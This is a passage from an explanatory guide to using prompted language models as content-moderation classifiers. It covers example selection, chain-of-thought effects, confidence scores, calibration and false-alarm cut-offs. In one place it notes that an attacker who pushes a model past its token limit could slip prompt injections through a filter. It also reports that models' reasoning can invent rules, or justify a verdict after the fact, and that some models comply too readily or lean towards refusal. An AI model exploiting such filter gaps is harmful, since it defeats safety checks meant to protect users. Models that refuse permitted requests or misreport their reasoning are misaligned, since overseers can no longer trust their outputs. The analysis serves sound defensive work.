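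The number of examples worth including depends on the task. In the same study, most models stopped improving at around 32 examples when there were two categories, but were still improving at 128 when there were 13 categories. With 200 examples, Mistral-7B reached an F1 of 0.943, close to the 0.948 it reached after one round of fine-tuning on 4,480. The paper describes this as needing 22 times fewer labelled examples, but the software chose the 200 separately for each text by searching the labelled training set, so people apparently still had to label far more than 200.

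Order matters most when there are few examples. When the same eight examples were shuffled, Mistral's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.048, compared with 0.006 for 64 examples. Putting all the illicit examples at the end made Mistral flag more harmless texts, while putting the benign ones there reduced false alarms but risked missing real cases. Mixing illicit and benign examples throughout the prompt avoids the worst of these errors. Moderators with only a few examples can also run the prompt with several different orders and take the majority answer.

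They should also compare the prompt with a version without examples. Mohammadi and colleagues found that adding examples to a definition raised some scores and lowered others. In Mishra and colleagues' audit, randomly chosen examples lowered F1 in all 12 comparisons.

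## What reasoning before the label adds, and when it misleads

Moderators can also ask the model for a chain of thought, so that the label y depends on the written reasoning z as well as on the message x. Over all the reasoning the model might write, the probability of a label is

p(y | x, with reasoning) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

A single run uses only one z from this sum, so the label depends partly on which line of reasoning the model happens to start.

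Reasoning before the label can help with the bus message, "Drop the case. I know which bus your daughter takes", which contains no violent word. The model might first write that the sender makes a demand, can find the reader's child, and has no innocent reason to mention the bus. With those statements in its input, the model can reach "Yes" much more easily. Reasoning can also split a hard decision into smaller ones, as Condrey did by asking separately whether a request was harmful and whether a model had refused it.

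The same mechanism can also lower accuracy. If the reasoning opens with "This message does not mention violence", that sentence makes "No" more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is right 85% of the time when it answers directly. When it reasons first, its first step is right 90% of the time, and the label is right 95% of the time after a good first step and 20% after a bad one. Accuracy with reasoning is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 87.5%. But if the first step is right only 80% of the time, accuracy falls to 80%, and the moderators would do better without the reasoning.

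Self-consistency is a partial remedy. The model writes several chains of thought independently, and the most common label becomes the answer. This removes occasional slips but not mistakes the model usually makes. If 60% of the chains for a message lead to the wrong label, a vote among five of them is wrong 68% of the time.

### When splitting a decision pays off

In *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) treat each reasoning step as a small classification problem. They argue that when a model chooses among N possible answers at once, its error is proportional to N^(2/d), where d is roughly the number of independent ways the inputs vary. If the model instead takes n steps with m options each, so that N = mⁿ, the total error is proportional to n · m^(2/d).

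When d = 4, the theoretical limit on the error has a relative size of 10,000^0.5 = 100 for choosing among 10,000 answers at once, and 4 × √10 = 12.6 for four steps with ten options each. With only four possible answers, it is 2 for choosing at once and 2.8 for two steps with two options each. These numbers are not error rates. Splitting the decision therefore helps a lot when there are many possible answers and does harm when there are few.

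This would be a problem for classification, since our threat rule has only two answers. But the theory assumes that the model can already identify the plausible next steps and goes wrong only in choosing among them. It doesn't cover reasoning that brings out a meaning the model would otherwise miss, as in the bus message.

### Topics and sarcasm

Guo and colleagues tested both possibilities on five classification datasets. They gave nine models instructions without examples and compared direct answers with six kinds of reasoning. Three were a plain chain of thought, self-consistency and a long chain of up to 2,048 tokens. The fourth, a tree of thoughts, explores several next steps at each point and takes the label from the best-scoring branch. The fifth, a graph of thoughts, lets branches merge. The sixth, a "bagging of cues", combines the tentative labels from separate fragments of reasoning.

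The table gives the average change in macro-F1, in points out of 100, for the five large models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Max.

| Task | Labels | Chain of thought | Long chain of thought | Tree of thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 4 | +0.8 | +1.4 | −6.6 |
| Type of question | 6 | +1.0 | +0.1 | −9.8 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 2 | −0.2 | +0.3 | −4.4 |
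| Irony in tweets | 2 | −0.4 | +2.4 | −0.6 |
| Sarcasm in tweets | 2 | +1.3 | +5.1 | +2.6 |

Guo and colleagues put the typical benefit of simple reasoning on large models at 1% to 3%, which seems generous given their own scores. Across the 25 combinations of large model and dataset, a plain chain of thought added half a point on average and lowered the score in ten cases. Self-consistency added about one point.

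Sarcasm detection gained the most from long reasoning, an average of 5.1 points, although it has only two labels, so the number of labels evidently isn't what matters most here. A news story's topic is usually plain from its vocabulary, but a sarcastic tweet means something other than what its words suggest, and written reasoning lets the model compare the two. The effect on sarcasm varied widely between models. Kimi-K2 gained 12.5 points and DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 10.3, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Max each lost a little.

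Small models varied even more. On sarcasm, a chain of thought lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 62.1 to 52.2 but raised Qwen3-8B's from 32.0 to 53.0, and a tree of thoughts raised Qwen3-8B's to 67.7. Qwen3-8B's direct answers were only 32% accurate on a task with two labels, so reversing every answer would have given 68%. The model must have strongly favoured one label, and much of the gain probably came from correcting that bias. On news topics, where there is little to search for, a tree of thoughts cut GPT-4o-mini's score from 82.8 to 48.0.

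Many of the strategies used 10 to 100 times as many tokens as a direct answer. Judging from the efficiency figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 on news topics, a chain of thought used about 5 times as many, a long chain 12 times, self-consistency 25 times and a tree of thoughts 80 times. The tree of thoughts also lowered the score by 16 points.

### When a direct answer isn't direct

All these gains are measured against direct answers, but models don't always answer directly when asked to. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open models to give only the final answer to mathematics and logic problems. On average, the models wrote more than 16 tokens for 43% of the mathematics problems and 32% of the logic problems. Many of these long answers contained reasoning.

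To force a direct answer, Ariel and colleagues wrote the opening words of the reply themselves and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens. For Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model that they ran with its reasoning mode off, the measured gain from a chain of thought depended heavily on whether the baseline was requested or forced answers. On competition mathematics, a chain of thought raised accuracy by 2.7 points over requested answers and by 16.0 points over forced ones.

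A simple formula explains most of the gap. If long answers are about as accurate as a chain of thought and short ones about as accurate as forced answers, then

gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers

where w is the share of requested answers that are long. For Qwen4-Max, w was 0.79, which gives 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points.

Guo and colleagues requested exactly one label but allowed up to 512 tokens, and on sentiment and irony Qwen3-8B used more tokens for its "direct" answers than for bagging of cues. Their results may therefore understate what reasoning contributes. But we can't use Ariel and colleagues' formula to correct the figures in the table, because they didn't test text classification.

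The right baseline depends on what the moderators would do without reasoning. If they would ask for a label and accept whatever the model writes, requested answers are the fair comparison. If they would read the probability of "Yes" as the next token, they are using a forced answer, and reasoning may help them more.

### Reasoning that brings in a spurious feature

Feature-based classifiers pick up spurious features from their training data, as ours did with "tonight". A prompted model can start relying on a spurious feature while it reasons, even without training data for the task. In the clearest example, from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), models predicted students' grades on a scale from 0 to 10. The prompt listed facts about each student's life, such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress level.

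Gema and colleagues had models predict the grades of 500 students. In the data, study hours have a correlation of 0.73 with grades, higher than any other feature, and several other features have little or no connection with grades. They varied how much the models reasoned by setting a token limit and giving instructions that ranged from "don't think" to "ultrathink", and measured how strongly each feature correlated with the predicted grades.

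Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on study hours. As its reasoning got longer, its predictions followed study hours less closely and sleep and stress more closely, and they became less accurate. For a student who studies eight hours a day, sleeps five and reports high stress, a quick prediction would be a high grade. With longer reasoning, the model would also consider exhaustion and anxiety, which both sound like good reasons to predict a lower grade. Once the model has written about them, that text is part of the input for its prediction, even if exhaustion and anxiety have little to do with grades in this group.

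So the model started with a sensible assumption, but its reasoning led it to drop that assumption. Sleep and stress gained influence because the model could easily write something plausible about them.

Labelled examples largely corrected the problem. When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades, all the models made smaller errors, and Claude Opus 4's predictions tracked study hours closely however long it reasoned. The written reasoning suggests that the models looked for the most similar students among the examples and used those students' grades as a guide.

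The effect varied across the nine models. Without examples, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini clearly got worse with longer reasoning. DeepSeek R1 did so only in part, Qwen3-32B improved, and the other four showed no clear trend. In a second version of the experiment, Gema and colleagues let the models choose how long to reason, took five answers for each student and sorted them by length. Only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini still got clearly worse.

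Gema and colleagues also designed their tasks to expose this kind of failure, and found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. The experiment is good evidence that reasoning can introduce a spurious feature, but it doesn't measure how often that happens. The models were also predicting a number from a list of facts. In our threat task, a model might make a comparable error by remarking on a message's bad spelling, taking it as a sign of anger, and then counting the anger as evidence of a threat.

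### Irrelevant text

Gema and colleagues found a similar problem when the input contained irrelevant details. They told models "You have an apple and an orange", added computer code or sentences about probabilities, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with little or no reasoning, but with long reasoning its accuracy fell to 85–90% with mathematical distractions and about 80% with code. With no set reasoning length and five mathematical distractions in the prompt, DeepSeek R1's accuracy was 70% for its shortest answers and 30% for its longest.

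The simple answer often came up in the reasoning before the models returned to the distractions, apparently because they tried to use everything in the prompt. OpenAI's o3 did better on these questions but had trouble with others that resembled famous puzzles. One question mentioned the chance that two people in a room share a birthday and then asked how many rooms there were. Models recognised the "birthday paradox" and began an elaborate calculation, although the answer was one. A keyword classifier makes a similar mistake when it flags the workout message because of the word "killing".

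*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) used distractions closer to what a deployed system might encounter: unrelated documents, old chat conversations, and misleading passages written to resemble the question. BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, is the most relevant of the 11 tests for us because the model has to pick one of a few fixed answers.

| Model | No distraction | Unrelated document | Misleading passage |
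|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.0% | 90.0% | 60.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 93.0% | 87.0% | 33.7% |

The more closely a distraction resembled the question, the longer the models reasoned and the less accurate they were. The length of the distraction didn't explain this. Lee and colleagues present this as a case where more reasoning reduces accuracy, but a confusing passage could cause both the long reasoning and the mistake. The fruit questions are stronger evidence, because Gema and colleagues changed the amount of reasoning while keeping the questions the same.

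Telling Qwen3-4B how to find relevant material barely helped on the misleading passages, raising its average score across the 11 tests from 24.6 to 25.0. Training it with rewards for correct answers raised the score to 31.5, and an additional reward for quoting the useful part of the input raised it to 33.4. Moderators who can't train the model can at least leave out material that the decision doesn't need, such as a user's entire message history.

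### Thinking modes and model size

Many recent models have a thinking mode that users can turn on or off, so researchers can compare the same model with and without extended reasoning. *AstroAlertBench* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using alerts from a telescope survey. Each alert consisted of three small images and 19 measurements, and the model had to decide whether it came from a supernova, a variable star, an active galactic nucleus (the bright centre of a galaxy), an asteroid or a fault in the image. There were 300 alerts of each kind.

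| Model | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Usable answers with thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | 22.3% | 8.4% | 317 of 1,500 |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 25.5% | 26.7% | 967 of 1,500 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 35.0% | 44.3% | 1,500 of 1,500 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.7% | 51.1% | 1,500 of 1,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.9% | 60.6% | 1,500 of 1,500 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that thinking helps large models and harms small ones. The last column suggests that much of the harm came from missing answers, which counted as errors. The smallest model usually failed to produce a usable answer within the 20,000-token limit. Among usable answers, its average accuracy across the five categories is about 24% in both modes, while the 35-billion-parameter model's is 39% with thinking and 25% without. The alerts on which a model finishes may be easier than the rest,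 so these figures could overstate accuracy with thinking. But they give little reason to believe that thinking made the smallest model's judgments worse.

For someone running the system, a missing answer is still a failure, but a different kind that a higher token limit or a fallback to a direct answer might fix.

The averages also don't show how unevenly thinking changed accuracy across classes. Nearly all of Claude Opus 4.7's improvement came from asteroids, where its accuracy rose from 3% to 57%. The largest Qwen model improved from 17% to 81% on asteroids but fell from 57% to 18% on supernovae. No model got more than 8% of the active galactic nuclei right, with or without thinking, and the best models mostly mistook them for variable stars. Each alert came from an object's first detection and didn't include a record of how its brightness changed over time, which more reasoning can't supply.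 Chen and colleagues suggest adding that record to the input.

Even with thinking off, the models wrote a short scientific rationale before choosing a category. The comparison therefore measures how much a long analysis adds to a short one, and the gain over a label with no rationale could be different.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a model could recover from a bad first answer. They gave each of five configurations of the commercial models 35 alerts on which it had rated its own reasoning poorly. The prompt included the model's original response and asked it to try again. Claude Opus 4.7 with thinking off corrected 15 of its 22 errors and kept all its correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed none of its classifications, although it rated its reasoning more highly the second time. An earlier mistake in the prompt therefore doesn't always determine the next answer, at least when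 a strong model is explicitly asked to reconsider.

### Models from late 2026

Researchers don't appear to have repeated the grade experiment on the newest models, but related studies from autumn 2026 still find tasks on which reasoning hurts. *PerSo* (2026) tests how well Qwen-3.5 models understand conversations in which one person tries to persuade another. Thinking raised the largest model's accuracy at identifying emotions from 41.0% to 48.8%. On intentions, two of the three model sizes did slightly worse with thinking, and the 35-billion-parameter version fell much further, from 73.8% to 66.5%. The paper's explanation is that emotions depend on subtle cues, which leave more for reasoning to work out. This fits Guo and colleagues' results on topics and sarcasm.

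*SyntaxBench* (2026) reports similarly mixed results on tasks that involve individual characters. With one example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B was more accurate without thinking, while thinking made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on tasks where its accuracy was already nearly perfect.

These are mid-sized open models, apart from the largest Qwen-3.5. According to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users turn reasoning off, so people who use them for classification can't easily find out how the models would do without it. They can still compare different amounts of reasoning on a labelled check set.

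### Whether the reasons explain the verdict

Moderators may also want written reasoning so they can explain a decision to the person whose message they removed. For that purpose, the reasoning should describe what actually led to the verdict, not just be convincing.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) casts doubt on this for a closely related decision, whether to comply with a user's request or refuse it. The experiments used four open models with about 7 to 20 billion parameters. In one experiment, the researchers kept the first part of a model's reasoning and had the model continue from there several times. Even when they kept only the first 20%, the continuations nearly always led to the same decision. Most of the later reasoning therefore justified a choice the model had, in effect, already made.

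Turning thinking on didn't help the models separate harmful requests from harmless ones either. Three tended to comply too readily, and the fourth shifted towards refusal. These shifts resemble moving a classifier's cut-off, which matters for detectors that must keep false alarms rare.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B judged sources partly by whether they described their methods professionally, but almost entirely ignored whether the numbers were possible. Reasoning neither caused nor fixed this flaw, since sources with impossible statistics scored within 0.03 of those with valid ones whether thinking was on or off. Somebody reading the models' reasoning might see a sensible discussion of methodology and wrongly conclude that the model had checked the source properly.

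But reasoning sometimes does affect the answer. In the grade experiment, the predictions changed as the reasoning got longer. In Ariel and colleagues' tests on competition mathematics, models were much more accurate when they could write out their working. A plausible explanation for these mixed results is that reasoning has the most influence when the model can't reach the answer directly. If so, we should be most suspicious of written reasons in easy classification tasks, where the model would usually give the same label without them. None of these studies tested that prediction across tasks.

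A correct label can also follow flawed reasoning. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measures how often models reach the right answer despite at least one failure in their reasoning, and finds that thinking models recover better than ordinary ones on tasks that need extended reasoning. An auditor who finds a mistake in the reasoning therefore can't assume that the label is wrong, or that the mistake affected it.

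Asking the model to grade its own reasoning doesn't help much. In Chen and colleagues' study, 11 of the 13 model configurations graded their own reasoning at an average of at least 4 out of 5 on more than 90% of the alerts, although the best configuration classified only 61% of alerts correctly. The more accurate models tended to give themselves lower grades.

A better audit is to change the message and check whether the verdict changes too. Suppose the model flags the bus message, and its explanation is that the writer knows how to find the reader's daughter. The moderators can replace the second sentence with "I know which bus goes to the airport" and submit the message again. If the model still answers "Yes", the mention of the daughter can't have been essential to the verdict, even though it was in the explanation. They can also compare the labels with and without reasoning, or across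 several chains of thought, to find messages where the reasoning changes the label.

Reasons written after the label, as in the review of humanities grants, can't have influenced it. Reasons written before the label can influence it but don't necessarily do so. In either order, a moderator can check whether the details cited are in the message and the rules cited are in the policy. This is worth doing because gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include invented rules. Reasons that pass this check can support a decision that a person has reviewed, even if they don't record how the model reached it.

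## Confidence scores, false alarms and rare classes

A model that labels most messages correctly can still produce more false alarms than correct detections if the target class is rare. In the earlier example with 100 threats among 10,000 messages, a false positive rate of about 1% made more than half of the flagged messages false alarms.

*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula:

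precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

Here p is the share of messages that are threats, R is recall and F is the false positive rate. When p is small, precision is reasonable only if F is very small. Moderators can lower F by flagging only messages whose confidence score exceeds a strict threshold, but they can't do this if the model outputs only "Yes" or "No".

### Where the score comes from

Logistic regression always provides a score, and training fits that score to labelled data. The score is therefore often well calibrated on new texts from the same source, so about 80% of the messages with a score near 0.8 are threats. Calibration can fail badly on other sources, as it did for Shen and colleagues' detector, which gave most human-written texts at least a 95% probability of being machine-written.

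A prompted model has three possible substitutes, and nobody has fitted any of them to the moderators' labels.

| Score | How to get it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token | Many commercial models don't reveal it |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a number from 0 to 100 | Models reuse a few round numbers |
| Share of votes | Run the prompt several times with random sampling and count the "Yes" answers | Ten runs cost ten times as much and allow only 11 values |

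A model's stated confidence in its answer has to be converted into the probability of a threat before it is used to rank messages, as Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) point out in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*. A "No" with 95% confidence means a 5% chance that the message is a threat. Without the conversion, that message would rank above one that got a "Yes" with 55% confidence.

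Token probabilities have become harder to get. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and that GPT-5.4 returns them only in some configurations. According to *VERDI* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini provides them only with reasoning switched off. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) reports that the provider returned an error when Astra's token probabilities were requested.

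### Reasoning under a strict limit on false alarms

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested how having a model reason before it gives a label affects recall when false alarms must stay rare. The two tasks were safety detection, deciding whether a user's request or a model's response was unsafe, and hallucination detection, deciding whether the supplied documents supported an answer.

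Each model labelled the same texts with and without reasoning. Chegini and colleagues wrote the start of the final answer themselves and read the probabilities of the two possible labels, such as "Safe" and "Unsafe". For each of the 15 test sets, they found the cut-off that flagged at most 1% of the negative cases and measured recall at that cut-off. These are the averages for three models that developers had fine-tuned for the tasks.

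| Fine-tuned model | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives, no reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, safety | 76.9% | 80.6% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Lynx-8B, hallucination | 71.9% | 83.0% | 46.5% | 35.4% |
| Lynx-70B, hallucination | 76.4% | 86.5% | 56.0% | 52.7% |

Reasoning made every model more accurate but lowered its recall at the strict cut-off. Both can happen because accuracy was measured at a looser cut-off of 0.5, where the safety classifier with reasoning caught 76.9% of unsafe texts but flagged 15.3% of safe ones. Guo and colleagues measured the effects of reasoning with macro-F1, which also reflects a single cut-off and can miss the same loss of recall.

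The difference matters a great deal when only 1% of cases are positive. This is what the safety classifier's rates would mean for 10,000 messages with 100 threats:

| Setting | Threats caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, cut-off at 0.5 | 77 | 1,515 | 5% |
| Reasoning, 1% false positive rate | 14 | 99 | 12% |
| No reasoning, 1% false positive rate | 40 | 99 | 29% |

With the strict cut-off and no reasoning, moderators would read 139 messages instead of nearly 1,600, but they would miss 60 threats. If only one message in 1,000 were a threat, precision would drop to about 4% even without reasoning.

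### Prompted models without fine-tuning

Chegini and colleagues also tested eight models that had not been fine-tuned for these tasks. Five were ordinary language models, and three, including QwQ-32B, were reasoning models whose reasoning they could suppress. Average recall at a 1% false positive rate was lower with reasoning than without it in all 16 combinations of model and task.

| Prompted model | Safety recall, no reasoning | Safety recall, reasoning | Hallucination recall, no reasoning | Hallucination recall, reasoning |
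|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 31.8% | 29.5% | 29.0% | 20.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 36.1% | 24.1% | 51.0% | 32.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 31.7% | 8.1% | 51.8% | 39.2% |
| K2-Think | 39.8% | 16.1% | 54.4% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 39.9% | 22.3% | 51.3% | 35.0% |

The accuracy gains were less consistent. Reasoning lowered accuracy in three of the 16 combinations, and on safety it added less than three points for every model except the smallest.

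Reasoning did better on some individual test sets, even under the strict limit. On CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid research, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of hallucinations with reasoning and only 26.6% without it. Its false positive rate with reasoning was already 2.4% at the ordinary cut-off, so the strict limit removed few correct detections. Reasoning also catches up as the limit loosens. For QwQ-32B on hallucinations, the two modes were level at a 3% false positive rate, and reasoning was 7 points ahead at 15%.

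These recall figures are probably optimistic for both modes, because Chegini and colleagues set each cut-off using the test set's labels, which a moderator wouldn't have. Labelling errors also have a large effect at such a strict limit on false alarms. If 1% of the texts labelled safe are really unsafe, a perfect classifier would reach the limit just by flagging them.

### How mistakes become certain

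To find out why recall fell, Chegini and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning after each token and measured the probability of each label. For one harmless request, the probability of "Unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. The average across all false alarms rose in the same way. Some of that rise was inevitable because the average included only texts that the model ended up flagging, but this selection did not require the probabilities to approach 100%.

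Extreme scores wouldn't be a problem if the classifier still ranked the texts correctly. Na (2026) notes in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* that recall at a fixed false positive rate depends only on this ranking, so stretching all the scores towards 0 and 1 would leave it unchanged. Recall falls when false alarms rank as high as correct detections.

Suppose a model's reasoning leads it to mistake 2% of harmless messages for threats, and it scores each of these above 0.99. To reach a 1% false positive rate, moderators have to set the cut-off above half of these mistakes, so they also miss every real threat that scores below it. Without reasoning, the same harmless messages might have scored 0.6, well below an open threat at 0.9.

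A likely reason is that each run uses only one of the possible chains of thought. A model may give two labels similar probabilities before it starts reasoning, but the chain it writes tends to support one of them, which pushes that label's probability close to 1 and hides the original uncertainty.

Na found a similar gap between a small encoder that gives only a label and a guardrail that reasons before giving one. At a 1% false positive rate, the encoder's recall was 44.8% and the reasoning guardrail's was 10.1%. The two models also differ in architecture and pretraining, so reasoning may not explain all of the gap. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of another reasoning guardrail's scores were at 0 or 1, which left almost no room to adjust the cut-off.

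Averaging the scores from the two modes recovers much of the loss. On CovidQA, it raised QwQ-32B's recall to 79.2%, higher than either mode alone. Chegini and colleagues write that the combination consistently matched or beat the better mode, but their safety results include exceptions, such as Qwen2.5-32B, whose recall was 33.0% with the combination and 36.1% without reasoning. The combination also takes slightly more computation than reasoning alone, since the model has to answer twice.

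Telling a model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain helped too. On ToxicChat, this instruction raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%. Skipping the reasoning still gave better results overall.

### Numbers that models state

Stated confidence did worst at the strict cut-off. In a separate comparison with a different prompt, Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B for a label and a confidence score from 0 to 100.

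| Score from QwQ-32B | Recall at 1% false positives, no reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

When the model answered without reasoning, its stated confidence caught nothing on five of the nine safety test sets. Yet the two kinds of score ranked texts similarly, with an average correlation above 0.8. Stated confidence probably failed because the model gave many texts the same number. If 3% of safe texts get the highest score, no cut-off can flag just 1% of them.

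Sun and colleagues measured how coarse stated confidence scores are in nine models on three yes-or-no datasets. The scores usually ranked texts well but typically took only six distinct values, and the most common one covered 58% of the texts. Asking for three decimal places made the ranking worse in all six cases they tried.

Asking ten separate questions about each text and combining the answers with logistic regression gave a much finer scale, typically with 228 distinct values, at ten times the cost. This improved the ranking mainly for weaker models and sometimes made it worse for strong ones.

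Hsiao argues that the usual preference for token probabilities is out of date, at least for recent GPT models. In tests of how well models judge summaries, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4's stated confidence held up better than their token probabilities on the more subjective questions. A warning in the prompt that the model had been overconfident in the past also made stated confidence more accurate. Together with a request to argue both sides, it reduced the calibration error from 12.7% to 9.1% for GPT-5.4 and from 10.2% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. (Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence.)

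That is useful for anyone whose model returns no token probabilities, but Hsiao didn't measure recall at a low false positive rate. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that the choice of measure can change which kind of score looks better, even when the answers are identical.

The share of votes isn't clearly better than the other two scores. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared all three on 50 difficult science questions with GPT-4.1-mini. The share of votes had the highest correlation with correctness, but it was only 0.31, and the differences between the scores were well within the margin of error.

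### The same problem on 2026 models

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, compared different kinds of score on newer open models. The models had to distinguish 150 prompt injection attacks from 150 harmless queries, half of which contained suspicious words such as "password".

| Model and score | Accuracy | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
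| Gemma4-8B, token probability | 83.7% | 97.3% |
| Gemma4-8B, stated probability | 82.7% | 65.3% |
| Gemma4-8B, stated after reasoning | 91.7% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, token probability | 76.0% | 94.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, stated probability | 82.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, stated after reasoning | 77.7% | 55.3% |

Gemma was most accurate with reasoning but had the highest recall with token probabilities and no reasoning. Reasoning improved its stated probabilities, as it had for QwQ-32B. Qwen scored low instead because it ran out of its 2,048 tokens on 39% of the attacks, and the software treated unfinished answers as "harmless". An attacker who can make a model reason past its token limit could get past such a filter.

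With only 150 harmless queries, a 1% limit allows a single false alarm, so one borderline query can change these recall figures considerably.

### Label bias and its correction

The examples in a prompt, and their order, can also make a model favour one label regardless of the message. *TriCalRAG* (2026) credits Zhao and colleagues with proposing a remedy, contextual calibration, in 2021. The method runs the prompt on inputs with no content to see which label the model prefers.

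*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a version that averages over three such inputs, including "N/A" and an empty message. If these give "Yes" an average probability of 0.7 (log-odds 0.85) and a real message gives it 0.6 (log-odds 0.41), the corrected log-odds are 0.41 − 0.85 = −0.44. This is a probability of 0.39, so the label changes to "No".

A later method, batch calibration (Zhou et al., 2024), estimates the bias from the average log-odds over a batch of unlabelled texts. This is risky when the target is rare. If 99% of messages are harmless, the average is close to the score of a typical harmless message, and a cut-off there could flag around half of the harmless messages. For long category names, *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) adjusts each label's probability for its number of tokens before estimating the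 bias.

Contextual and batch calibration subtract the same amount from every message's log-odds, which moves the cut-off without changing the ranking. This can make the labels much more accurate, but it can't improve recall at a 1% false positive rate.

The same is true of the standard corrections that use labelled data. If z is the log-odds from the model, temperature scaling and Platt scaling are

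p = sigmoid(z / T) and p = sigmoid(az + b)

With a temperature T of 2, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.88. Platt scaling is logistic regression with the model's own score as the only feature. Its constant b can also correct scores that are skewed toward one label.

Delaunay tested temperature scaling and Platt scaling on current models. On SNLI's sentence pairs, Gemma4-8B was right only 68.7% of the time because it favoured one label, and its calibration error was 28.6%. Temperature scaling cut that error to 5.3% but left accuracy unchanged. For Qwen3.5-4B's stated probabilities, which took only a few values, temperature scaling raised the calibration error from 9.3% to 14.4%, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.7%.

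These corrections don't need many labels. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), 50 labelled examples were enough for a substantial improvement on mathematics questions. For people who can train the model, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a training method that reduced the calibration error of voting from 30.5% to 18.2% on unfamiliar data.

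Sometimes the wording of the instruction causes false alarms. Delaunay asked models whether a patient needed "immediate care", while the correct labels counted only patients who needed resuscitation. Gemma4-8B also classified all the urgent but less critical cases as needing immediate care. Naming the excluded cases in the question raised its accuracy from 66.7% to 89.0% and cut its calibration error from 33.3% to 10.1%.

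### Setting the cut-off

To set a cut-off with a 1% false positive rate, the moderators need labelled harmless messages from the place where they will use it. With 1,000 of them, they can choose the score that only ten exceed. The true rate will then usually be between about 0.4% and 1.6%. Recall is harder to measure because it requires labelled threats, which are rare. If 1% of messages are threats, the moderators would have to read about 10,000 randomly chosen messages to find 100 threats.

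They also need to know the error rates if they use the model to estimate how common threats are. Suppose that the true share is 1%, recall is 80% and the false positive rate is 1%. The model flags 0.80% of all messages correctly and 0.99% wrongly, so threats appear to make up 1.79%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) corrects for this with a standard formula:

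true share = (flagged share − F) / (R − F)

Here that gives (0.0179 − 0.01) / (0.8 − 0.01), or 1%. The correction works only if F is up to date. If F rises to 2% unnoticed, the estimate more than doubles, although the number of threats hasn't changed.

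## Tasks where trained classifiers do better

Trained classifiers usually do better when the right answer depends on regularities that exist only in the labelled data. Suppose our moderators have always treated a message as a threat if it gives somebody's home address, but never wrote that down. A classifier trained on their past decisions can learn this habit, but a prompted model can't, because the habit is neither in the instruction nor in anything the model learned from pretraining.

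Trained classifiers can do better when a task depends on arbitrary category boundaries or relationships between numbers in a table. On a stable task with thousands of labelled examples, they can also pick up many weak patterns that nobody would think to put in a prompt.

### News topics, emotions and credit risk

Butler and colleagues compared prompting and training on three datasets using Claude Haiku 4.5, which isn't a frontier model. One dataset has news stories on four topics, and another has online comments labelled with one of seven emotions. The third has credit report figures written out as text, used to predict whether an applicant is at risk of defaulting on a home equity line of credit.

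| Method | News topics | Emotions | Credit risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 80.0% | 31.3% | 62.3% |
| Ten yes-or-no features, first draft | 82.7% | 34.7% | 65.3% |
| Ten yes-or-no features, revised | 81.3% | 41.0% | 69.0% |
| Haiku 4.5, zero-shot | 89.7% | 38.7% | 50.7% |

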